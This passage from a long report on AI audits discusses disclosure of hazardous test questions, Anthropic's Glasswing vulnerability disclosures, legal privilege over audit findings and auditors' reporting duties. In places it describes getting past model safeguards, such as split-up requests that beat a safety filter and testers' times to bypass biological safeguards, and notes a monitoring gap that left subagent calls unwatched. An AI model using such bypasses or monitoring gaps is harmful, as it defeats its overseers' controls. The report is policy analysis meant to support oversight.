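| Test questions | Anyone who built or ran the test | Months, to write new ones | Yes, at a cost | A few samples, and the rest when the test retires |

An auditor's test materials about weapons could help an attacker more than the separate facts in them would, because they may bring scattered facts together, correct errors and point out the steps where beginners fail. The usual objection to secrecy is that much weapons knowledge is already in textbooks and journals, which is a fair point about any single fact but doesn't address the help that the combined materials could give.

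Publishing test questions can create danger even when the people who benefit from a leak intend no harm. Suppose a model can answer 40% of a 200-question test, and 50 of the questions leak into its training data with their answers. If the model memorises those 50 and still gets 40% of the other 150 right, it scores 110 out of 200, or 55%. This effect, which researchers call contamination, makes a model look more dangerous than it is on a test of dangerous knowledge. Training on leaked requests from a test of safeguards is worse, because it makes the model look safer than it is.

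Publishing a few test questions lets critics judge their quality while the rest stay usable. An evaluator can then compare scores on the published and unpublished questions, since a large gap suggests contamination. Even unpublished questions pass through the developer's computers when an evaluator runs the test. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) states that OpenAI gives evaluators "zero-data retention where needed", meaning it does not store their questions or the model's answers.

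### How coordinated disclosure works

For software flaws, the usual compromise is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder reports the flaw privately and publishes it later. Anthropic follows this procedure for flaws that its Claude models find in open-source software, much of it as part of Project Glasswing, a programme it launched in April 2026. Anthropic (2026) describes most of the steps on a public dashboard:

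1. Claude models search the code and produce a list of candidate flaws.
2. One of six outside security firms tries to reproduce each flaw, rates its severity and writes a report. Some findings skip this check, for instance when a project asks to receive everything.
3. The project's maintainers, the people who look after the software, receive the report privately.
4. The maintainers normally have 90 days to release a fix. VulnCheck, a security firm, notes that Anthropic can add 14 days if they are making progress, and can change the deadline in extenuating circumstances.
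5. Anthropic publishes the details when this period ends.
6. Users install the fix, which can take much longer. Attackers can meanwhile compare the old and new code to work out what the flaw was.

A publication deadline gives maintainers a reason to fix a flaw quickly. Without one, a company could leave the flaw unrepaired for years while its users knew nothing about it. But the threat to publish works only if the finder is prepared to carry it out, and publishing before there is a fix exposes those users to attack.

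### Why the deadlines are under strain

The Glasswing flaws are in ordinary software, not AI models, but they show what can happen when AI finds faults faster than people can repair them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that VulnCheck counted 217 findings marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger on November 2, and 4,866 more that maintainers had received but the ledger did not list as fixed.

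Anthropic counts 629 patches. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that this includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a fix, whether or not they answered the report. About 4% of the reported flaws have been fixed by VulnCheck's count, and 12% by Anthropic's. VulnCheck found only 15 more fixes than in September, while Anthropic's total had risen by 208 from the 421 that Garrity (2026) recorded in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, as Cornelißen points out, and its claim that fixes have stalled looks too harsh. Even so, most of the reported flaws have no known fix by either count.

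By May 22, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws, according to a message in the archives of Openwall (2026). Even if all 629 patches were for those reports, 967 flaws would still have had no patch in November, well past the 90-day deadline, though some may since have turned out to be duplicates or mistakes. Publishing all of these on schedule could have given attackers hundreds of usable flaws, but waiting for every patch would make the deadline meaningless.

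Longer deadlines are also risky, because someone else may find the same flaw. Garrity counted 18 cases in which maintainers had released a patch before Anthropic reported the problem. Someone else had presumably noticed those flaws, and an attacker could do the same. Anthropic uses the label "duplicate" when two of its own findings turn out to be the same bug, so the ledger's 1,654 duplicates are not evidence that others found the same flaws.

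Checking takes time as well. The outside firms had reviewed only 6,376 of 37,966 candidates by November, and Anthropic had sent 3,225 reports straight to maintainers without that check. Poireault writes that the maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, examined 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities. Severity ratings do not help much in deciding what to fix first. Garrity found that Claude had rated 91.5% of findings as critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3% of them.

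According to Cornelißen, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only as public issues since October 26, with no private stage, because of the "avalanche" of reports. This seems a sensible way to save effort for serious flaws, provided the first severity rating is right.

Auditors who use AI agents to test a model, as METR's investigators used them to read transcripts, could create a similar backlog by finding more failures than the developer can examine. A single deadline for all findings would then make little sense, so auditors could set short deadlines for the few they have reproduced and rated as severe, and combine the rest into failure rates.

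### What changes when the fault is in a model

OpenAI published seven principles for outside safety assessments on September 22, 2026. According to *OpenAI names the four things it wants safety assessors to test* (Constantin, 2026), the principles would give developers time to fix findings before publication and let them request redactions. OpenAI also asks assessors for practical advice on repairs. This approach is close to normal practice in software security, and reasonable for a weakness that the developer can repair. Its success will depend on whether each agreement has an end date and whether the two sides agree on what counts as a fix.

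A programmer can often fix a software bug by changing a few lines of code, but a model's behaviour comes from its training, and no particular line makes it answer a harmful request. The developer can block the exact wording an auditor used, but other wordings may still work. So it is better to define a fix as a lower failure rate on new requests, with a limit on how many harmless requests are blocked. In the invented audit of a safety filter, the developer might have to reduce the failure rate on split-up requests from 40% to below 5% without blocking more than 3% of harmless requests.

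The same trick may also work on several companies' models. If the auditor warns only the client, the others stay exposed and may learn of the problem from the published report. Warning every company lets them all start repairs but makes a leak more likely. They will also finish at different times, and waiting for the slowest could delay publication indefinitely. A common deadline seems fairer, with the auditor publishing the failure rates first and the method a little later.

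Unlike most software makers, developers who run a model on their own servers can update it for every user at once, without waiting for anyone to install a patch.

They lose this advantage if they release the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run it. People who have downloaded the weights can keep using the old version and can remove its safeguards. Developers therefore need to fix faults before release. OpenAI did some of this work for its open-weight model gpt-oss. It trained versions of the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and outside assessors reviewed the methods and results. OpenAI changed its training process in response to their comments, and recorded which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected others.

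Once a model's weights are public, delaying publication of a finding gives the developer no chance to repair the copies people have already downloaded. The delay may still give others time to prepare, for example by strengthening the checks companies make before they sell DNA to order. An auditor should name the defence the delay is meant to help, because otherwise the delay could last as long as the copies exist.

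### How evaluators report hazardous results

Evaluators mostly deal with these problems by publishing rates and conclusions without the prompts or laboratory procedures behind them. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute compared the biological safeguards of two models released six months apart. Its testers needed about 10 minutes to find a general way past the earlier model's safeguards and more than seven hours for the later one's. These times show that safeguards had improved a lot and that skilled testers could still get past them, without revealing how to do it.

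SecureBio did something similar in 2025 with its virology test. It reported that o3 scored 44% and that experts averaged about 22% on questions chosen to suit their own specialities, but it did not put the full set of 322 questions online. OpenAI has also summarised work by specialists who tried their own biological scenarios on a version of GPT-5 that answers any request, then judged how much the answers would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice. Such judgements are less exact than test scores, but they may better reflect how much the model would help someone in practice.

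Some published statements are too brief to be of much use. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* credits British and American government testers, whose work included testing safeguards against biological misuse, with "concrete improvements in our systems". Readers can infer that the testers found something worth fixing, but not whether it was a small gap or a complete failure. Publishing the failure rates before and after the repair would have shown this with little risk.

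Even a score published without the test questions can help an attacker choose which model to use. The benefit is probably small, since anyone can try several models and compare the answers. The score is much more useful to regulators and customers, who could not easily run the test themselves. They cannot judge the questions without seeing them, so they depend on a trusted reader to do so, an arrangement the STREAM standard allows for.

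Readers can't assume that a detail was left out of a report because it was dangerous. Under the contract terms that OpenAI published in November 2025, assessors needed the company's written approval before publishing, and OpenAI said it reviewed their work for confidentiality and factual accuracy. A prompt could therefore be missing because it was hazardous, revealed a trade secret or involved a disputed fact.

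### Is "security" an excuse?

The same redaction can protect users from attack and the company from embarrassment. Swire's follow-up article, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, treats the effects of disclosure on security and on the organisation's own position as largely separate questions. When a company has an interest in hiding an audit finding, someone should therefore examine the security argument on its own, but the company's interest doesn't prove that publication would be safe.

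The most useful check is to ask what an attacker could do with the disputed sentence that they could not do without it. In the invented audit, security would be a reason to remove the wording of the successful requests but not their number. The security argument is also weak if the method is already on public forums, where attackers are more likely than customers to see it.

The company's behaviour is also evidence of whether publishing a flaw would be dangerous. If the company says a flaw is too dangerous to publish but has assigned nobody to fix it, either the danger is exaggerated or the company is neglecting it, and both are worth reporting. A company with a real security concern should also be willing to release the details once a fix works. Long secrecy alone does not prove bad faith, though, because some flaws have no complete fix. In those cases, the auditor can retest the model regularly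 and publish the new failure rate each time.

Anthropic's ledger lets the public see that details are being withheld without revealing them. Each of its 7,349 entries contains a cryptographic fingerprint of one finding, like those that could protect a redacted report. Before the maintainers are told of a flaw, the public sees only the fingerprint and a date. Anthropic adds the status and severity once it has sent the report, and names the project and the type of bug when the disclosure period ends. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), it never removes a fingerprint, even if it withdraws the finding. VulnCheck could therefore publish an unflattering count without learning which projects had unrepaired flaws.

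The ledger leaves out more than 30,000 of the candidates, and its commitment dates come from Anthropic's own records, so an outsider can't use them to prove when Anthropic first knew of a flaw. But AI auditors could keep a similar list for each company, with the date, severity and status of every finding. Readers might then see, for example, that three of twelve serious findings were still open after a year, without learning how to exploit any of them. A company would find it hard to object to such a list on security grounds.

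## Can an audit report be used against the company in court?

A company could still object to such a list on legal grounds, because a dated record of unrepaired faults would help anyone who sued it. But in the United States, an opponent can usually get far more than a list. Before a civil trial, each side can demand documents from the other through discovery, which covers anything relevant to a claim or defence, proportionate to the needs of the case and not privileged. A confidentiality agreement or a redaction in the public version does not make a report privileged. The judge may later keep the report from the jury, but by then the opponent's lawyers have read it and know whom to question.

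### What a company may hold back

Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a lawyer and a client made to get or give legal advice. It can extend to an expert who helps the lawyer understand the client's information, such as an accountant who explains the client's books. It does not apply if the client wants the accountant's advice rather than the lawyer's. It also does not cover facts, so a company cannot hide a filter's failure rate just by telling a lawyer about it.

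Work-product protection covers documents that a party or its advisers prepare because of an existing or reasonably expected lawsuit. An opponent can sometimes overcome this protection by showing that it has a substantial need for the document and no practical way to get the equivalent elsewhere.

A third protection, the self-critical analysis privilege, would cover candid internal reviews even if no lawyer took part. A federal court applied it in *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970) to protect a hospital's staff reviews of patient care. But many courts have rejected the privilege or applied it narrowly, so an AI company would be unwise to rely on it. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), a federal appeals court refused to protect routine safety reviews done before an accident, partly because companies have good reasons to carry them out anyway.

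The company has to prove that a protection applies. It must also list the documents it is withholding, so its opponents usually learn that a document exists. The judge can read disputed documents in private.

German courts have no comparable procedure. Under section 142 of the Code of Civil Procedure, a judge may order a party to produce a document that one of the parties has referred to, but a party cannot demand everything relevant and search through it. A rejected job applicant who had never heard of an audit could not refer to it, so even a bare announcement that the audit took place would help. The EU's new Product Liability Directive goes further for products, including AI software, that reach the market after December 9, 2026. An injured person with a plausible claim can ask the court to order disclosure, and if the company does not comply, the court must presume the product was defective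 unless the company proves otherwise. The directive does not cover claims based on discrimination alone, so it would not help the job applicant.

### Four data breaches

Few courts have ruled on AI audits. The closest precedents concern the reports that security firms write after a data breach. As Kosseff (2016) pointed out, these firms' work is not privileged on its own, so companies often have their lawyers hire the firms. Lawyers hired the investigators in all four cases below, but only Target was able to withhold most of the disputed material.

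| Case | Would the company have needed the work anyway? | Who received the results? | Did the court order disclosure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target (2015) | Probably not, because separate investigations covered its business needs | Mainly Target's lawyers | Only of updates to the board |
| Capital One (2020) | Yes, it already had a contract for the same work | Regulators, an accounting firm, the board and about 50 employees | Yes |
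| Clark Hill (2021) | Yes, it had no other full account of the attack | Lawyers, some leaders and IT staff, and the FBI | Yes |
| Rutter's (2021) | Yes, it wanted to know whether attackers had reached sensitive data | The company directly | Yes |

A federal court ordered Capital One to produce the security firm Mandiant's report on a breach that affected about 106 million people. The bank's lawyers had hired Mandiant on the terms of its existing contract with the bank. According to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Court Compels the Production of Cybersecurity Firm's Incident Response Report* (2020), the bank paid from a "business critical" budget and only later relabelled the cost as a legal expense. Willkie (2020) adds that four federal regulators received the report. The court accepted that lawsuits had been likely, but was not persuaded that the report would have been different without them.

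In *Wengui v. Clark Hill PLC* (2021), a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, the law firm Clark Hill said it had run two investigations of a cyberattack, one to keep its business going and one to help its lawyers. The judge found little evidence of the business investigation. Clark Hill had said earlier in the case that its understanding of the attack came solely from its lawyers and their consultants. The consultants' report also contained pages of advice on improving security, which a company needs whether or not anyone sues.

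The convenience store chain Rutter's lost partly because of its own executive's testimony. According to the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania's *In re Rutter's Data Security Breach Litigation* (2021), the executive, who had signed the investigators' contract, testified that he had not been contemplating lawsuits at the time and that the investigators would have done the same work even if there were no lawsuits.

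Two Verizon teams separately investigated Target's data breach, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota in *In re Target Corporation Customer Data Security Breach Litigation* (2015). One worked for the credit card companies, and the other helped Target's lawyers prepare for lawsuits, some of which customers had already filed. Target had handed over the first team's report and copies of computer data, so its opponents could work out how the breach happened without the second team's work. The judge did order Target to produce the chief executive's updates to the board, because they concerned business matters and contained no legal advice.

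These rulings depend on whether the company would have needed much the same report if nobody had sued, and on who received it. Wide circulation matters mainly as evidence of why the company commissioned the report. If engineers use it to make repairs, the company will struggle to show that it commissioned the report for its lawyers.

The results are still hard to predict. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, note that courts phrase the test differently and give different weight to the same facts. Experian protected a report from disclosure by withholding the full version from its own response team, and Marriott protected one that included security recommendations. Running two investigations, as Target did, is also expensive, and McGuireWoods (2024), in *Can Any Data Breach Investigation Report Deserve Protection*, doubts that companies can realistically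 be expected to pay for both. Dissent (2025), in *Privilege Under Pressure*, reports that two lawyers advise companies to assume that communications with a forensic firm will not be privileged.

### Most AI audits would fail the test

A routine audit has a weaker claim to protection than a breach report, because no particular lawsuit is expected when the auditor writes it. After a breach in 2015, the health insurer Premera Blue Cross tried to withhold technology audits from 2013 and 2014. According to Schwarcz and colleagues, the court held that the audits were a normal business function and that putting lawyers in charge of them did not change this.

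The same reasoning should apply to most voluntary AI audits. Anthropic and OpenAI invite METR to find faults and inform the public, and neither purpose has much to do with a lawsuit. A court would probably order a company to produce the passages it cut from the public version, though the court could limit who reads them.

Audits required by statute are even harder to protect from disclosure in court. Developers in Illinois will have to commission theirs whether or not anyone sues them, and an opponent in a lawsuit could request the unredacted copy. The exemption from public-records requests does not determine whether a court can order the developer to hand it over. Schwarcz and colleagues argue that a technical service does not become privileged merely because the law requires it and a lawyer coordinates it. They acknowledge that a report by the Sedona Conference, a legal research group,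 suggests otherwise for some legally required assessments.

A company can probably keep the results of a private practice audit confidential. In a 2019 case, the restaurant chain Arby's was able to keep private its communications with a consultant whose only job was to help a lawyer judge whether Arby's met the payment card industry's security standard. An AI developer's lawyers could hire such a consultant before the official audit. If the practice audit found ten problems and the official auditor found only six of them, outsiders might never learn about the other four.

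Some firms use this protection as a selling point. *AI auditing* (2024) describes Luminos.Law, a law firm that audits AI for large companies. The firm markets much of its work as "privileged and confidential", so outsiders cannot see many details of how it works.

### Mobley v. Workday

The main ruling on lawyer-led tests of an AI system comes from a lawsuit against Workday, which sells hiring software. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and every application failed. He and the other plaintiffs allege that Workday's screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. They asked for the data, code and results of the company's own bias tests.

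In May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that all of this material was privileged. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* lists three facts that persuaded her: Workday's lawyers had chosen the test data, the purpose was legal advice rather than business, and Workday had not given the data to a regulator. A district judge upheld the order in June.

The plaintiffs objected that putting a lawyer in charge of a data file does not make technical work privileged. According to Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, the court answered that raw data is not privileged, but a lawyer's choices about what to compile and how to analyse it can reveal legal thinking. Workday claimed privilege only over the material its lawyers had shaped.

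In practice, the plaintiffs also could not get the raw data. Workday's customers hold the job applicants' records, and the court found that Workday had no right to demand them. Maatman and colleagues report that some customers had already told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. The plaintiffs did get Workday's equal-employment filings and federal contractor compliance documents. Workday uses the same tools to hire its own staff, so these documents may show what it knew about differences between groups.

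The ruling is in some tension with the breach cases. A company that sells hiring software has an obvious business reason to test it for bias, and the Clark Hill judge might have asked whether Workday would have run the tests anyway. Workday's best answer is that it gave access only to people who needed the tests for legal advice. That restriction may keep the evidence from the engineers who could fix a biased tool, although lawyers can still tell them to change it.

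Houston Harbaugh, which defends employers, calls the order the most detailed federal ruling so far on privilege in AI bias tests. It warns that the order does not bind other courts, and that a company that tests routinely to comply with regulations would probably lose a claim of privilege. Workday ran these tests itself, so they were not strictly an AI audit. Lawyers who hired an outside auditor could try the same approach, but a report that only lawyers may read would be of little use to customers or the public.

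### How sharing ends the protection

A company can waive (lose) a document's legal protection by sharing the document. Showing privileged advice to any outsider can end attorney-client privilege. Work-product protection usually survives disclosure unless the document reaches an opponent or someone likely to pass it to one. In *United States v. Deloitte* (2010), a federal appeals court held that Dow Chemical had not lost work-product protection by showing documents to its financial auditor.

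Disclosure to regulators is a bigger problem, because most courts reject "selective waiver", the idea that a company can show a document to the government and still withhold it from everyone else. K&L Gates cites a 2012 appeals ruling that such a disclosure waives the privilege "as to the world at large". A company may lose the privilege even if it was obliged to disclose. Mondaq's *Disclosure of Privileged Communications and Work Product to Regulators* describes a case in which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gave privileged material to a Defense Department audit agency. The court treated the disclosure as voluntary because the university had chosen to become a defence contractor.

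Sharing the details of a test with a business customer is risky for a similar reason, since the customer may sue if the product fails. Announcing only that the tests exist is safer. The court ruled that Workday did not waive the privilege by mentioning its bias testing in a public "AI Fact Sheet". The plaintiffs also argued that Workday had given test data on another product to an outside auditor. The court rejected that argument too, but Houston Harbaugh does not explain why, so the ruling is a poor guide to what companies can safely show an auditor.

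A company also risks losing the privilege if it relies on a favourable test in its defence. If it tells the court that its tests found no bias, it cannot easily refuse to let the other side examine them.

### The exception for banks

Under 12 U.S.C. 1828(x), a bank that gives privileged information to a banking agency as part of supervision does not waive any privilege it could claim against others. Lathrop GPM's *Protection for Privileged Information Disclosed to CFPB Clarified* explains that banks therefore do not have to choose between obeying their regulators and keeping their privilege. JD Supra's *What's Privilege Got to Do With It* notes that the rule also allows bank examiners to question a bank's own lawyers fully.

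The statute preserves a privilege but does not create one. It could not have rescued Capital One's report, which the court found had no work-product protection to begin with. (The secrecy of examiners' own findings rests on separate rules.)

At least one AI law, Colorado's AI Act of 2024 as originally passed, let the attorney general demand documentation from developers and users of high-risk systems and provided that handing it over would not waive privilege. Lawmakers later postponed the act. Congress wrote similar rules into cybersecurity laws in 2015 and 2022. Copying the rule into other AI laws would let regulators see more and do little harm to injured people, since they could not have obtained a privileged document anyway.

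### Do companies avoid writing findings down?

The best evidence comes from cybersecurity. Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed more than 60 people, including lawyers, investigators, insurers and regulators. They found that lawyers often restrict investigators' direct contact with the client, keep the investigators' conclusions from most of the client's staff, and tell investigators not to recommend improvements. Law firms increasingly tell investigators not to write a final report. According to The Stack, investigators who do write one are often told to leave out remarks about best practice.

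Lawyers have also given this kind of advice openly. After the Capital One ruling, Sullivan & Cromwell suggested that companies decide after each breach whether they need a report, and limit its circulation if they do.

*Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) draws on 69 expert interviews to study how lawyers and insurers influence the response to breaches. It shares three authors with the other study, so the two are not fully independent. Interviews can establish that a practice exists, but not how common it is or how many later breaches a written report would have prevented. Lawyers are involved often enough for the practice to matter. Schwarcz and colleagues cite the security firm CrowdStrike, which reported that outside lawyers directed 49% of its investigations in 2020.

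AI developers have the same incentive. An auditor can report a fault orally, or describe a serious failure as an "opportunity for improvement". This will be harder in the Illinois audits, where material deviations must be explained, but the auditor still decides what counts as material.

### Should the law protect audited companies?

Fear of lawsuits can deter a company from ordering an audit even when the audit would prevent harm. Suppose a model has already injured some users, and an audit has a one-in-five chance of finding a serious fault. If it finds one, repairs will save the company $10 million in future claims, but the report will add $15 million to what the company pays for past injuries. The audit would therefore lose the company an average of $1 million, plus the auditor's fee. A company that considered only its own finances would refuse the audit, however many people the repairs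 would protect. On these assumptions, companies that have already done more harm have a stronger reason to avoid an audit, even though they need one more.

Capital One also argued that denying protection would discourage companies from planning ahead with a security firm that already knew their systems. The court replied that companies could use different firms, teams or contracts for the legal work. That is easier for a large bank than for a small company, and it may be hard for AI developers too, because few outsiders can do a deep audit.

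Secrecy may deprive injured people of their best evidence. Mobley does not know whether Workday's tests showed discrimination. If they did, the privilege would protect a company that knew about it. Secrecy can also weaken a company's incentive to fix a known fault, because no court will learn that the company knew.

The deterrence argument is much weaker for mandatory audits. For embedded assessments, which are voluntary, Charnock and colleagues recommend that contracts cover legal protections and what happens if a court demands documents. A contract can require the auditor to warn the company of a demand so that the company can object, but the contract cannot overrule the court.

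Brundage and colleagues propose safe harbours, rules that would protect auditors and other good-faith testers who meet set conditions from being sued or losing their accounts with a developer. These rules would not keep an auditor's findings out of a lawsuit against the developer.

Other safe harbours limit the company's liability. Under a Texas AI law in force since January 2026, a company can avoid liability for a violation that it discovers through its own testing, including attempts to break its system. Only the state can sue under that law, so the rule does not take compensation away from injured people. An early version of California's SB 813 would have gone further by giving developers certified by an outside body a defence against some claims for injury or property damage. That would have given developers a strong reason to choose a lenient auditor, and made it harder for people harmed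 by their models to win compensation.

Schwarcz and colleagues suggest a better compromise for data breaches, which would protect the material that investigators produce, whether or not a lawyer is involved, but require companies to disclose specific evidence and analysis about the attack. For an AI audit, this could mean protecting the auditor's recommendations and early drafts while giving injured people the test results, the model version and the dates on which the company learned of each fault. An auditor could then give frank advice on repairs, and a company that had known about a fault for a year could not hide that from the people it had harmed. Lawmakers would still have to decide how to distinguish test results from advice, and companies would have a strong incentive to label their worst findings as advice.

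## Must an auditor report serious findings to the authorities?

By the time an audit finding comes out in a lawsuit, somebody has usually already been harmed. A regulator could act sooner if the auditor had to report the finding to it. Financial auditors have had such duties for decades, and their experience gives some idea of what a similar duty would do in AI.

### What financial auditors must report

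In the United States, the duty comes from Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, which Congress added in 1995. The statute, reproduced in GovInfo's *Audit requirements*, requires audits of listed companies to include procedures designed to give reasonable assurance of detecting certain illegal acts. An auditor who finds signs of one goes through these steps:

1. The auditor decides whether an illegal act probably took place and how it would affect the accounts.
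2. Unless the act is clearly trivial, the auditor tells management and makes sure that the board's audit committee knows.
3. The auditor reports to the whole board if three conditions hold: the act is material to the accounts, neither management nor the board has put things right in good time, and the failure is serious enough that the auditor expects to resign or to depart from its standard opinion.
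4. The company then has one business day to notify the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and must give the auditor a copy of the notice, according to the text in Justia's *2019 US Code* (2019).
5. If the copy does not arrive, the auditor has one more business day to send its own report to the SEC. Resigning does not remove this duty.

The auditor therefore reports directly to the SEC only after the company has had several chances to act. The SEC treats these reports as confidential investigative records, so the public does not normally see them.

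Article 12 of EU Regulation 537/2014 is broader. It requires auditors of listed companies, banks and insurers to promptly tell the supervising authority about anything that may lead to a material breach of the rules governing the company's business, a material threat to its survival, or a refused, qualified or adverse audit opinion. They do not have to wait for the board.

The British duty grew out of the collapse of the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI), which regulators closed in July 1991 after its auditor, Price Waterhouse, reported widespread fraud. At the time, British law allowed a bank's auditor to speak to the regulator without breaching confidentiality, but did not require it. An official inquiry led by Lord Justice Bingham recommended turning this right into a duty, and the duty took effect in 1994. Today a financial firm's auditor must report, among other things,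 a reasonable belief that the firm may have broken a relevant rule, if the breach may be of material significance to the regulator.

| Duty | Does the company get a chance to act first? | Protection for the auditor | Penalty for staying silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Section 10A | Yes, at management and board level | Nobody can bring a private lawsuit over what the auditor's report to the SEC states | A civil fine, if the failure was wilful |
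| EU Article 12 | No | A report in good faith breaches no contract or legal duty of secrecy | Set by each country, and may include fines and temporary bans |
| UK financial firms | No | A report in good faith breaches no duty to the client, if the auditor reasonably believes it is relevant to the regulator | A fine, public censure or disqualification |

American auditors have rarely reached the last step. GAO's *Securities Exchange Act* (2000), a review by the US Congress's audit office, found that the SEC had received six Section 10A reports by December 14, 1999, although the duty covered thousands of companies and had first applied to financial years starting in 1996. Reports seem to have stayed rare since then. PolicyRisk's *SEC Reinstates Rule for Reporting Ignored Corporate Illegalities* summarises a 2025 notice in which the SEC estimated the extra paperwork at five hours a year for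 all companies combined.

Such low numbers could mean that the duty works very well, because companies fix problems to keep the auditor from going to the SEC. They could also mean that it hardly works, because auditors who want to keep a client can always conclude that one of the conditions isn't met.

Where the reporting threshold is lower, an auditor can be fined for not reporting a suspicion, as happened in Britain. In 2024 the Financial Conduct Authority fined PwC £15 million for not reporting that, while auditing the 2016 accounts of the investment firm London Capital & Finance, it suspected the firm might be involved in fraud. PwC eventually satisfied itself that the accounts were accurate, but it still should have reported the suspicion. London Capital & Finance collapsed in 2019 with more than 11,000 investors. Under Section 10A, an auditor who had cleared the accounts would probably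 have had nothing to report to the SEC.

### What binds AI auditors in December 2026

None of the American AI laws enacted so far requires an auditor to warn the authorities about a dangerous finding. The Illinois act (SB 315) puts its duties on the developer, which must "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit" (quoted in Charnock et al.). If the auditor found an urgent danger partway through the audit, the act would not require it to tell anyone outside the company.

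California's SB 813 does not require state-designated auditors (IVOs) to include any findings in their yearly reports, and AB 1405 does not require auditors to send findings to the state either.

The nearest European equivalent is Article 45 of the EU's AI Act. Some high-risk systems, mainly biometric ones, may need a certificate from an outside body before they go on sale, and Article 45 requires that body to tell a national authority when it refuses, suspends or withdraws a certificate. The requirement doesn't cover the general-purpose models that METR and the other embedded assessors examine.

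An auditor may still choose to warn the authorities. California's SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to set up a channel for developers and members of the public to report critical safety incidents. An auditor could use it, but only for events that meet the act's narrow definition, and the act does not protect the auditor if the company then sues for breach of confidentiality. AI auditors in California are therefore worse off than British bank auditors before 1994, who at least had a legal right to speak.

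The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, still a discussion draft in Congress, would make IVOs immune from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct, according to Kalkar and colleagues. This immunity would make it safer for auditors to report serious findings but would not require them to.

### Escalation by contract

Without a statutory duty, the contract between auditor and developer has to determine where a serious finding goes. Charnock and colleagues describe four options.

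With **no formal procedure**, the auditor tells the developer about a finding and relies on the developer to fix it. METR's test of Anthropic's monitoring in March 2026 seems to have worked this way. Anthropic fixed one bug, which had left calls to subordinate agents unmonitored, less than 24 hours after METR found it. But METR's public report describes no procedure for what to do if Anthropic declined to fix a problem.

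The contract can instead require that **a senior employee responsible for safety**, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, review the findings and oversee the response. This way, findings reach someone outside the team that caused the problem. But that employee may want to play down bad news, or may lack the authority to order an expensive repair.

A serious or unresolved finding can then go to **an oversight body**, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust or a company's board. Reporting to such a body helps only if it is independent and can compel management to act.

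Finally, the auditor can write a largely unredacted report for **a government body**. The contract would name the body, set the threshold for reporting, and specify what the auditor must still leave out. Charnock and colleagues would reserve this for exceptional cases, such as a possible crime or an imminent threat to safety.

They recommend using these routes in order, for much the same reason that Section 10A starts with management. The developer can usually fix a fault fastest, so it should hear about it first, and each later step is a fallback if the one before it fails. For now, they ask developers to commit only to the steps inside the company. They would add reporting to the government later, because developers who can refuse an assessment might do so if it could lead to a government report.

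This is realistic, but it leaves the final decision with the company as long as assessments are voluntary. Charnock and colleagues also do not specify what should count as serious enough to escalate, which is the hardest part to write into a contract.

### Whistleblowing when the formal routes fail

An individual evaluator who thinks everyone has ignored a danger can still go to the authorities alone. Charnock and colleagues want contracts to preserve this option by including exceptions to confidentiality and protection against retaliation by the developer or the evaluator's own employer. A contract that requires the evaluator to notify the developer first could delay or deter a warning.

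Legal protection for outside evaluators varies by jurisdiction. SB 53 protects a developer's employees if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, but not an outside auditor's staff. The EU's 2019 directive on whistleblowers also covers self-employed people and the staff of contractors, so an evaluator in Europe may be better protected.

Employees who speak to an auditor also take a risk, as a dispute at OpenAI shows. The company dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the end of September 2026. The Wall Street Journal first reported that they had allegedly given confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation, according to Sinkewicz (2026) in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*.

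OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information and broke clear company policies. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, without linking the dismissals to the Hugging Face attack or to contact with METR. Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI has not published the specific violations.

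The researchers describe the dismissals differently. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He says OpenAI told him, orally but not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says OpenAI told her it was dismissing her because she had opened an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and never removed it, although she had asked. Balesni worked with other companies on keeping AI models easy to monitor. According to the joint letter that the three published on October 8, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three of them for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

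Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not shown its evidence and the researchers have an interest in defending themselves. The two accounts are also partly compatible, since Korbak could have shared something that OpenAI's rules forbade while sincerely believing that his role required it. A written list of what METR's contact was allowed to tell METR would have made the dispute much easier to settle.

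Whoever is right, the dismissals may make other employees more careful about what they tell an auditor. The three wrote that colleagues were now afraid to speak, and that OpenAI might use the affair to limit outside auditors' access. OpenAI did include METR in its November agreements, though critics thought the agreements were too narrow. Twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives also asked Sam Altman to protect whistleblowers, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026).

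Whistleblowing is a poor substitute for a duty to report, because it depends on one person's willingness to risk a career, and the company can always reply that the person broke the rules. The company could not say this of an auditor whom the law required to report.

### Would a duty do more good than harm?

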